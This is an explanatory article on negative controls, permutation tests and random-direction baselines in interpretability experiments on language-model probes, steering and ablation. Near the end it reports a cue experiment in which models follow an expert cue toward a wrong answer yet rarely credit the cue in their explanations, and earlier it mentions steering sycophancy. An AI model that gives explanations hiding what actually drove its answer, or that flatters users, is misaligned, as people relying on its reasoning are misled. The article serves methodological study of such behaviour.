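# Negative controls and halting thresholds in interpretability experiments

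## What a negative control is and why interpretability experiments need one

A negative control is a run of an experiment without the thing under study, so it should show no effect. Biologists testing whether a compound stops bacteria from forming a film on a plate leave the compound out of some wells. If no film forms in those wells either, something other than the compound is stopping it.

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network represents and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. Its methods nearly always return a number, which can look impressive even when there is nothing to find. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six such failures from research on how language models represent refusal and morality. In each, a broken measurement gave a plausible value instead of an error.

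### What the experiments measure

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For every token of the input (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of four language models that Raj (2026) studied in *How Far Can You Steer?*, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers treat each list as a vector, a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The numbers are not labeled with what they represent.

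A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. They might run sentences through the network, record the activations at each word, and train the probe to predict each word's part of speech. If the probe is also accurate on new sentences, they conclude that the activations encode part of speech.

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a property. To get one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Raj took 900 prompts, each with a sycophantic answer and an opposed one. For each prompt $i$ there are then two activations, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, and the direction is the average difference between them:

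$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Raj then rescales $v$ to a standard length and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs: $x' = x + \alpha v$. This is called steering. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

Ablation means removing a component's activation to see what changes. Suppose a model continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", but writes "is" once a researcher ablates one component. The component then looks necessary for grammatical agreement. However, something has to replace the removed activation. The simplest choice is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, so there is no reason to treat it as neutral. Researchers also use the component's average activation, or its activation on some other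 input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), these two replacements keep the model closer to its usual range and delete only the information that varies across the inputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe patching as overwriting some of a network's activations with cached ones from a run on a different input, then observing the output. This takes three passes through the network, one on each input and one with the swap. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, patched Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on prompts that ask for the capital of the country containing a given city. The prompt never names the country, so the model has to supply it. If swapping in an activation from a prompt about a city in another country changes the capital in the answer, the activation carried something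 the answer depends on.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists grammatical agreement among the tasks whose circuits researchers have looked for with patching.

### How a high score can arise without the claimed structure

Start with probes. A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on this problem, offers a comparison with photography: nobody credits a camera with having learned to recognise objects because a classifier trained on its pictures can do so. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, a strong probe can extract anything that one could extract from the sentence. In particular it can detect which word it is looking at and memorise the right answer for that word, without the network drawing any distinction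 between nouns and verbs. (The post's remedy, a score called selectivity, subtracts what the same probe achieves on random labels.)

Even an accurate probe can mislead about what the network does. In Merin's capital-city prompts, a probe could read the unnamed country at the last token with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy from layer 12 on. Yet replacing the model's whole state at that token did not change the answer, so the model was not using the information at that point. Merin also found that every token varied in the prompts, even a colour word in an irrelevant added sentence, left a trace at the last position. So a probe that seems to read a sum the model has computed may be reading the two numbers in the question and adding them itself.

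Researchers also need a control for searching across layers. They rarely know in advance which layer holds a property, so they probe many and report the best score, which is partly due to luck because the scores are noisy. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in networks that process brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine of those cases, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the network's output, but the advantage vanished. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed twelve layers per model, found a smaller effect, with a gain of only 0.001 to 0.019 from picking the best layer. Researchers can't tell in advance how large the effect will be, but they can find out with a control that repeats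 the whole search.

Steering and ablation experiments are hard to interpret because any disturbance to a network tends to have some effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how language models represent their assistant persona, notes that almost any direction, added strongly enough, visibly changes the output. Depending on the layer, between 15 and 31 per cent of its random directions had effects consistent enough that it did not class them as "indistinct". In ablation, the value that replaces the missing activation may conflict with what the other components carry, which gives the later layers misleading information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this effect spoofing and argues that it accounts for most of the damage that the usual ablation methods measure. If so, a large drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence of what information the component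 held.

Human judgement needs a negative control too. A common way to describe a direction is to collect the sentences whose activations lie furthest along it and look for a theme. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a 2021 test of this method by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of 25 genuine coordinates of the activation space, and for 82 per cent of 33 random directions. The samples are small and come without confidence intervals, but they give no reason to think the genuine coordinates are more interpretable than random directions. Annotators found a pattern in only 14 per cent of sets of randomly drawn sentences, so they weren't seeing patterns in everything. Sentences that lie far along any direction seem to have something in common.

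In 2009, a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this warning to neuroscience.

### Controls, null distributions and halting rules

Laboratory scientists have long used negative controls, and *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the term in epidemiology, where researchers often can't randomise. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) reports that researchers apply the term to quite different things, including patients on the current standard treatment. The paper defines a "null" control as one where researchers assume, from prior knowledge, that the outcome equals the value that means no effect. That value is 0 for a change in blood pressure, 1 for a ratio, and 50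 per cent accuracy for a probe that chooses between two equally common classes.

In interpretability, a negative control is a run of the same analysis after the researcher has removed the structure they are looking for. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions used by epidemiologists following Lipsitch and colleagues. The control must have no causal link to the thing under study, and it must be open to the same biases as the real comparison. Shuffling the labels before training a probe meets the first condition, since random labels have nothing to do with the activations. Whether it meets the second depends on how closely the researcher repeats the rest of the analysis. If the real analysis picks the best of twelve layers and the control uses only one, a control score near 50 per cent gives no evidence about the effect of picking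 the best layer.

Which structure the researcher removes also matters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), on models' explanations of their own behaviour, builds two null directions for every test item, and a finding can pass the test against one but fail against the other. The first direction is refitted on shuffled labels, which reveals any effect that the fitting procedure produces alone. The second is a random direction with the same statistics as real activations, which reveals whether any typical direction would have moved the output.

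A positive control tests the analysis on a case where the effect is known to exist, so the analysis should find it. Without one, a null result is hard to interpret. In one study, Merin checked a standard probe on something the model had certainly received, the last digit of the largest number in the question. The probe scored 40.8 per cent, the same as always guessing the most common digit. A later test with prompts that differed in a single digit showed that such a digit was present in the activations. Without this check, the probe's failure on a more interesting quantity would have looked like evidence that the model never computed it.

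A single control run gives one number, which may be high or low by chance. Repeating the run with new random shuffles or new random directions gives a null distribution, the spread of results that the analysis produces when the structure being sought is absent. Bots and colleagues describe a method that estimates this spread from many negative controls (37 and 67 in its two original applications). The centre of the distribution may differ from the value that theory predicts. If the centre is not zero, the analysis is biased, and the researcher judges the real result against the shifted distribution.

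A halting rule is set in advance and stops the experiment when a stated quantity crosses a threshold. The quantity need not come from a negative control. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes a preliminary stage that would go on to a blinded causal test only if the model first passed a strict screen of its behaviour. The model didn't pass, so that stage stopped, and a causal test came only later in the study. A rule tied to a negative control works the same way, except that the experiment stops when the control gives a positive result.

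### A baseline to compare with, or a check to pass

Researchers use controls for two purposes, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

When a control serves as a baseline, its result is part of the final comparison. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a direction that makes models decline to answer. It repeated the steering with random directions almost perpendicular to the real one and found no clear trend in how often the models abstained as the strength increased. The paper concludes that the effect depends on the direction of the push, not on its size alone. The control used a single generation run, so it could have missed small effects. The comparison would still have been informative if the random directions had raised abstention a little and the real direction had raised it a lot.

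The control has to pass before anyone interprets the real result. Hunter and colleagues describe a brain-stimulation study in which one group received no intervention, so its performance should not have changed. Some participants in that group nonetheless changed significantly in response accuracy, so the effects in the treated groups had to be interpreted cautiously too. Subtracting the untreated group's change would not have explained where it came from. Hunter and colleagues stress that a control detects a flaw but does not repair it, so they recommend running controls in a pilot study, while the design is still easy to change.

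Merin's main test includes both a baseline and a check that can void the result. To find out whether a model uses an intermediate value, Merin swaps only the part of the activation that seems to carry the value and compares the result with a baseline, swapping a random part. The value counts as used if the real swap changes the answer in at least 10 percentage points more of the cases than the random swap does, with a confidence interval for the difference above zero. Swapping the whole activation, the positive control, must also work. If it doesn't, Merin records the test as "unscorable", regardless of the comparison.

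Whether a negative control should serve as a baseline or a check depends on what a non-zero result would mean. A strong push along a random direction can be expected to have some effect, so a rule requiring exactly zero would stop good experiments. With shuffled labels, however, a probe has no legitimate way to predict the labels of items it hasn't seen. Accuracy well above 50 per cent therefore points to a fault in the analysis or to luck, so a check makes sense. But a check is riskier than a baseline. Bots and colleagues warn that researchers who let a negative control rule out a study may abandon work that would have been useful. They ask such researchers to publish the assessment so that others can criticise it.

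### An invented probe experiment

In a hypothetical but typical experiment, researchers want to know if a language model's activations encode whether a statement is true.

- Half the statements are true and half are false, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.
- The researchers train probes at 12 layers, with 5 seeds at each layer. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run.) That makes 60 probes.
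- They score every probe on 200 held-out statements, which play no part in training.
- For the negative control they reassign the labels among the statements at random, with a fresh shuffle for each seed, and train and score all 60 probes again.
- Their halting rule is: stop if any shuffled-label probe exceeds 55% accuracy. On 200 statements that means 111 or more correct.

Because the rule uses the word "any", the decision depends only on the highest of the 60 scores. The rule still looks reasonable, since five points above chance sounds like a fair allowance for noise and "any" sounds strict.

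A halting rule can go wrong in two ways. A false halt occurs when the rule stops a sound experiment, for instance because one probe out of 60 happened to get 111 random labels right. The false-halt rate is the probability that a sound experiment is stopped. A missed fault occurs when a faulty experiment passes its control, and the missed-fault rate is the probability that a faulty experiment passes. Suppose that 40 of the 200 held-out statements are copies of statements in the training set. With the true labels, a probe can raise its score by memorising those 40. In the control, the shuffle gives each copy a new label unrelated to the original's, so memorising no longer helps, the scores stay near 50 per cent and the control passes.

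Both errors also occur in epidemiology, where a negative control can show an association when the main comparison is unbiased, or show none when two opposing biases cancel (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023, *Negative controls*). The false-halt rate depends on the halting rule and the set-up, so the researchers can calculate it before training any probes. The rate of missed faults also depends on the type and severity of the fault, so it has no single value. Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 per cent would make false halts rarer but let through more of the faults that raise shuffled scores. It would make almost no difference to detecting the 40 copied statements, because they don't raise shuffled scores at all.

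## Shuffled labels and random-label tasks in probing

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced the selectivity score mentioned above. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network and how much from the probe's own capacity to learn, so they trained the same probe on the same activations for a second task with meaningless answers.

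### Control tasks and selectivity

For part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags, Hewitt and Liang drew one tag at random for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout the corpus, and "ran" as a number. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that guessing was about as hard as before. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorizing the tag assigned to it in training. It has to guess the tags of words that never occurred in training.

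They called this a control task, and selectivity subtracts its score from the accuracy on the real tags. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

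The three probes were practically tied on the real tags. But the large one also got nearly 93 per cent of the random tags right, so its 97.3 per cent on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo distinguishes nouns from verbs. The problem was worse on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control for this task gave every distinct word one of three arbitrary rules (attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence). A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably help. Smaller hidden layers and weight decay helped, but only at some settings.

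Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe tagged slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang propose that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag.

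The control task here is a baseline, not a check to pass. A linear probe is working as it should even when it gets 71 per cent of the random tags right.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a network that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations $R$ and the property $T$, meaning the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property:

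$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so a more accurate probe gives a closer estimate, and choosing a weaker one for its selectivity makes the estimate worse.

Proponents of this view accept its awkward consequence that researchers would learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle one could reconstruct a sentence from its activations. The activations of a whole sentence therefore contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does.

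Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table, and selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising when so much of knowing a language is memorisation.

Pimentel and colleagues use a control that changes the activations instead of the labels. It replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, not on its sentence, and measures how much information is lost. They compared the activations of multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in eleven languages. On parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of the languages, by less than 9 per cent in each. In the other six, the estimated gain was negative. The true gain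 cannot be negative, because the activations contain the word. The probes, trained on limited data, had failed to extract all the information. So even with this control, the result depends on how easily a probe can extract the information, which Pimentel and colleagues concede they have no measure of.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by splitting up the probe's loss:

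$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term is the gap between the probe's predictions $q$ and the best possible predictions from those activations, $p$. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that fits well, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction between these two explanations still holds. Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls, with almost the same error.

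That second claim has weaker support. When the paper ranked over 10,000 probe settings by both criteria, the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. The paper calls this high agreement because it matches the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, but those correlations never exceeded 0.18 either. The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, which is false in a control task because the word determines the label and the activations encode the word.

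Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. When they reset GPT-2's weights to random values, accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent for a linear probe and from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent for a probe with a hidden layer, so control accuracy also depends on the model. A third probe, which tunes a prompt for the model, had the lowest selectivity of the three, and so ranked worst on that measure, but ranked best by how little it learned from the randomised network.

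My reading of this exchange would be too generous if it declared a winner, but selectivity clearly measures the probe and the activations together.

 A network whose activations make word identity easy to read will tend to get low selectivity, whatever else it represents about grammar.

*Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses random labels to correct a ranking of attention heads, the components that move information between words. The heads are ranked by how well each one links a verb to its subject or object. One control pairs the verb with an unrelated word from the same sentence and labels the pair as if the relation held. A second puts one of the words into an ungrammatical form. Heads that do well on these false examples have probably learned which words often occur together, so Ma and colleagues move them down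 the ranking. This reduced false identifications by about 12 points in both models they tested, without hurting performance on the real relations.

### The permutation test

Selectivity is a difference between two scores, and it doesn't indicate how large a difference could arise by chance. A permutation test addresses a narrower question about chance. It estimates how often an analysis would score this well if the labels had nothing to do with the activations.

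1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record one number, $T$, such as the accuracy at the best layer.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer and of any settings, and record the same number.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, with a new shuffle each time, to get $T_1, \ldots, T_B$.
5. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

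If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one more random arrangement. The real result is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ results, and it ranks first with probability $1/(B+1)$. The 1 in the numerator counts the real result, so $p$ can't fall below $1/(B+1)$, however strong the effect.

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) illustrates this floor. Zhao rated 636 sentences on a scale from despair to inner peace and trained probes to predict the ratings from five kinds of representation. With 200 shuffles, all ten tests gave $p = 0.00498$, or 1/201, because no shuffle matched a real result. The p-values were identical even though $R^2$ (the share of variation in the ratings that the probe predicts) ranged from 0.632 to 0.791. Dividing a 5 per cent error rate equally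 among ten tests requires $p \le 0.005$ in each, which is barely above the smallest value 200 shuffles can give.

The invented truth experiment uses five shuffles, one per seed. Its lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, so a permutation test could never give a significant result. Lowering that minimum to 0.001 takes 999 shuffles, or 59,940 probes at 60 per shuffle.

Some linear probes can be tested on shuffled labels without repeating the full fit for each shuffle. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses probes fitted by ridge regression to look for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Such a probe's predictions are the product of the labels and a matrix that depends only on the activations. Braun computes this matrix once per layer and data split, so each shuffle then requires only one multiplication. Running 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers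 takes an estimated few seconds on a laptop.

### Repeating the selection

Researchers are most tempted to cut corners in step 3. Suppose the activations in the truth experiment contain nothing about truth. With 200 held-out statements, each layer's score then averages 50 per cent with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the twelve layers' scores were independent, the best of them would average 55.8 per cent. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower.)

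Only about 5 per cent of shuffled runs at one fixed layer reach that 55.8 per cent, so a typical result from an experiment with nothing to find looks borderline significant. If each shuffled run picks its own best layer, the null distribution also centres on 55.8 per cent, and the result no longer looks significant.

Zhao chose layer 24 of one model in a preliminary sweep that considered how well each layer predicted the ratings. The permutation procedure uses layer 24 throughout. This probably doesn't matter for an $R^2$ of 0.778, since the shuffled runs stayed near chance, but it could change the conclusion in a marginal case.

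In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models play 75 social roles at five levels, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation of the bottom two levels from that of the top two. The roles fall along this direction almost in order of level, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. However, they used 60 of the 75 roles to compute the direction. With so few points in a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly any split of the roles gives a direction that separates them.

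A permutation test that keeps the observed direction and shuffles only the levels does not account for this. When Qin and colleagues rebuilt the direction for each shuffle, the ordering was no longer significant, and neither was the separation between the top two levels. The ordering may still be real, because it also appeared in a separate experiment that tested each direction on a subject area not used to build it. That result is better evidence than the correlation of 0.95.

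Braun used simulated activations with no contamination to measure how not refitting the probe affects the false positive rate. One common method, a bootstrap over items, resamples the examples but keeps the fitted probe. At a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, it gave false positives in 3.0 to 8.7 per cent of runs. The permutation test, which refits the probe every time, gave them in 2.0 to 2.5 per cent.

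### What to shuffle

A shuffle destroys some relationships in the data and preserves others, depending on what the researcher treats as one unit. In the earlier example, 40 held-out statements were copies of training statements, and the control missed them because the shuffle gave each copy its own label. If the researchers instead give every distinct statement one random label that its copies share, a probe that memorises gets all 40 copies right, plus about half of the remaining 160. Its accuracy is then about 60 per cent (120 out of 200), and the control catches the fault.

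The same applies to words. If each occurrence of a word gets its own random tag, memorising the training tags doesn't help on new text, and a sound probe scores at chance. In Hewitt and Liang's control, all occurrences of a word share a tag, so memorising does help. The choice between them depends on the purpose. Shuffling by occurrence is suited to finding faults in the analysis, while shuffling by word is suited to estimating how much of the probe's accuracy could come from memorising words.

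Twenty prompts about the same scenario, with similar wording and related labels, provide far less evidence than twenty independent examples. Shuffling their labels one by one treats the prompts as independent, which can make the null distribution too narrow and the p-value too small.

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, deal with this by shuffling labels in groups. They wanted to know whether a model's activations reflect whether a piece of evidence bears on a particular causal question. Their training set has 144 prompts from 18 scenarios, with four labels: the evidence favours the claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns a different question. In each permutation, they draw one relabelling per scenario and apply it to all its prompts, so every "favours" in one scenario might become "challenges". Prompts in the same scenario that shared a label therefore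 still share one after the shuffle.

Kong and Li shuffled only the training labels. The test set consists of 49 pairs of prompts with identical evidence but different questions, and shuffling its labels would have broken up the pairs. A pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both prompts correctly. The probes got 18 to 21 pairs right in three models, with $p = 0.001$ each time, the lowest value that 1,000 permutations allow. In most analyses, Kong and Li fixed the probe's one adjustable setting in advance. Where they chose it from the data, they repeated the choice for every permutation.

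If the test labels were left unshuffled, the control in the truth experiment would again miss the 40 copied statements. A probe trained on shuffled labels would memorise random answers for them, and those answers would match the real test labels only half the time, so the control's accuracy would stay near 50 per cent.

### What an above-chance control reveals

When every example has its own random label, a score on new examples that chance can't explain means that information about the test labels has leaked into the analysis.

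For instance, researchers might keep only the 100 activation coordinates that correlate best with the labels, and choose them before setting the test statements aside, so that the choice uses the test labels. With shuffled labels, the same procedure picks 100 coordinates that happen to fit those labels, and the probe beats chance on noise. But the researchers will see this only if they choose the coordinates again after each shuffle. If they keep the coordinates chosen with the real labels, accuracy on the shuffled labels stays near 50 per cent and they miss the leak.

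Braun requires a random-label run of the whole analysis for this purpose, and expects most leaks to come from how researchers standardise the activations or split the data into training and test sets. Choosing the best layer on the test data also raises the control score, as in the 55.8 per cent result above. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the control score falls back to 50 per cent once they fix the layer in advance, the choice of layer caused the rise.

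Braun adds a control that doesn't require shuffling individual labels. The control randomly splits questions that the model is believed never to have seen into two halves, then runs the entire protocol as though one half were suspected of contamination. Over twenty splits, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 0, the protocol is finding contamination where there is none.

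### A confound that shuffling misses

Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the activations, including the misleading ones. Suppose that the true statements in the truth experiment tend to be longer. In the held-out set, 70 of the 100 true statements have more than ten words, compared with 30 of the 100 false ones. A probe that uses only length, and classifies every statement over ten words as true, gets 70 true and 70 false statements right, for an accuracy of 70 per cent.

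After a shuffle, about half of the long statements and half of the short ones carry the label "true". Length no longer predicts the label, and the scores centre on 50 per cent just as they would without the confound, so no threshold on the shuffled scores can detect it. The permutation test cannot detect it either. A score of 70 per cent is more than five standard deviations above chance, so with 999 shuffles the researchers would almost certainly report $p = 0.001$. They could correctly conclude that the activations predict the labels, but not that the activations encode truth.

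Researchers can detect this with a nuisance baseline, which is the same kind of classifier trained on the suspected confound instead of the activations. Here a classifier trained only on the word count also reaches 70 per cent, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond length. If the probe had scored 78 per cent, the extra 8 points could have come from truth or from another surface feature that the baseline left out, such as negation.

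There are two other ways to deal with a known confound:

- **Matching.** The researchers keep 30 true and 30 false statements from the long ones, and the same from the short ones. On these 120 statements, the length rule gets exactly half right. The cost is a smaller test set, which raises the standard deviation from 3.5 to 4.6 points.
- **Shuffling within length groups.** Long statements exchange labels only with long ones, and short with short. Now 70 of the 100 long held-out statements are still "true" after every shuffle, so a probe that reads length scores 70 per cent on the shuffled labels too. The null distribution moves up to about 70 per cent, and the real result no longer stands out.

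All three methods work only for confounds the researchers have thought of. A broad text baseline covers more confounds. In Zhao's study, a simple model of word and word-pair frequencies reached an $R^2$ of 0.444, against 0.634 to 0.791 for the probes. Vocabulary alone can therefore account for a large part of the probes' success, although all of it looks like a discovery about the representations when the probes are compared with shuffled labels. Kong and Li's text baselines did worse, succeeding on at most 4 of the 49 pairs, so surface wording is a less likely explanation there.

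Braun treats the confound as the central difficulty. Many datasets for detecting contamination compare texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, which also differ in topic and style. Earlier work that Braun cites had separated such texts well without using the model. Braun's baseline therefore combines token embeddings from before the model's first layer, frequencies of short character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the text. "Excess separability" is the probe's accuracy minus this baseline's accuracy.

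Braun then found that testing this difference can itself mislead. In simulations with no contamination, a test of the largest excess across layers gave false positives 3 per cent of the time with a 96-feature baseline and 98.8 per cent of the time with a 1,200-feature baseline. Given the same data, a classifier estimates the weights of its features less accurately when it has more of them. The larger baseline was therefore less accurate (57.0 against 65.2 per cent), which left a gap that looked like a finding. In the truth experiment, word count alone reaches 70 per cent, but a baseline that combines it with thousands of other text features might reach only 62. Researchers should therefore report a small baseline alongside the large one.

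Braun's final method compares how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer with the same profile for two groups of unseen questions. On models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, it gave one significant result, $p = 0.0075$. But the permutation test had treated the comparison profile as exact, when it was also an estimate. The profile's random variation was larger than that of the null distribution, and when Braun included it, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

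## Shuffled, random and sign-flipped directions in steering and ablation

Steering and ablation change a network's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. The negative control for these interventions is a second direction that doesn't represent the property being studied, which researchers add or remove in the same way as the real one. If the output changes just as much, the effect doesn't depend on what the real direction represents.

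The outcome depends heavily on how researchers choose the second direction. There are four common choices, from roughly the easiest to beat to the hardest:

| Control direction | What it shares with the real one | What could still explain the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, of equal length | The size of the push | Any direction typical of real activations might do the same |
| Random, matched to the activations' covariance | Also the way activations usually vary | The real direction might simply disturb the model more |
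| Random, matched on side effects | The amount of disturbance on unrelated text | The fitting procedure might produce such directions from any labels |
| Fitted by the same pipeline to shuffled labels | The examples and the whole fitting procedure | A confound that goes with the labels, such as sentence length |

The order is only rough, because researchers can combine the requirements, for instance by also matching a shuffled-label direction on its side effects.

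### Random directions of equal length

A real direction can have a much larger effect than random ones. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered prompts on which a language model failed, and moved the model's activations halfway towards those from the unaltered prompt. The margin in favour of the correct answer rose by 2.153, and the model recovered on 51.4 per cent of the prompts. Random shifts of the same length raised the margin by 0.013, and the model recovered on 2.8 per cent.

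Beating random directions shows that the real direction does better than directions unrelated to it, but a direction that was only half right would probably beat them too. This is because random directions are almost perpendicular to the real one when there are many dimensions. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Between a fixed direction and a random one in $D$ dimensions, it has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016.

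A random direction is an even weaker control for ablation. Ablating a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, that part is typically 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it hardly changes anything.

Large random vectors can change a model's output, and what researchers conclude from them depends on what they measure. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector as long as the "anger" steering vector left GPT-2-XL's completions looking much the same, but one ten times as long changed them noticeably. At equal length, the random vector changed the output tokens more than the anger vector did, so a score that only counted changed tokens would have ranked the random vector higher.

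*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for models that grade text. Random directions lowered the average grade in all 20 runs, while the real direction raised it. The random directions were damaging the model's judgement, and the sign of the change distinguished this damage from steering.

The advantage over random directions can also be small. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compared the largest accuracy drop from a real direction with the average drop from 20 random ones. The largest drop was 10.8 times the random average on synthetic data and 2.7 times on a sentiment task, but only 1.3 times on a harder three-class task. Comparing a maximum with an average favours the real direction, so the ratio of 1.3 is weak evidence that the real direction matters more than a random one.

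### Matching the activations and the side effects

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a direction drawn uniformly at random isn't typical of them. Researchers can instead draw the direction from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.

How a random direction is constructed matters. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) criticises an earlier baseline that pointed from the current activation towards a randomly generated one. That direction includes the negative of the current activation, so moving along it also partly erases the current activation. The paper's replacement baselines leave the current activation out. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses differences between randomly chosen real activations, which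 automatically have the right covariance. These differ from ordinary steering directions only in that the pairs have no concept in common.

Even then, two directions of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match their controls on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push, on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. For a small push of strength $c$ along $v$,

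$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the probabilities are to a push in each direction. Giving all the vectors the same length does not equalise $v^\top F v$. Luo and colleagues instead adjust $c$ for each direction until the KL divergence falls between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour itself.

Raj used the same idea in the steering study described earlier, with 48 prompts about other behaviours. The procedure came within 10 per cent of the target divergence in 94.7 per cent of attempts, though such a match holds only for the kind of prompt used to make it.

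### The cue experiment

*What Would Falsify It?* shows that a direction can beat a random control but not a shuffled one. When a language model explains an answer, it might draw on what caused the answer or make up a plausible story. Telling these apart requires answers with a known cause, so the study began each multiple-choice question with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option.

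This cue raised the rate at which three models chose the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22 per cent. But two of the models attributed their answers to the expert in under 2 per cent of their explanations, and the third did so in 6.4 per cent.

Each question also had a second version, in which the expert favoured a different wrong option. The study kept the answer to be explained the same in both versions, so only the explanation could differ. It modelled the activation for question $i$ and cue $c$ as

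$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

where $\alpha_i$ depends on the question, $\beta_c$ depends on the option that the cue names, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is noise. Subtracting one version from the other removes $\alpha_i$. The direction for changing the cue from option $X$ to option $X'$ is then $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$, rescaled to length 1.

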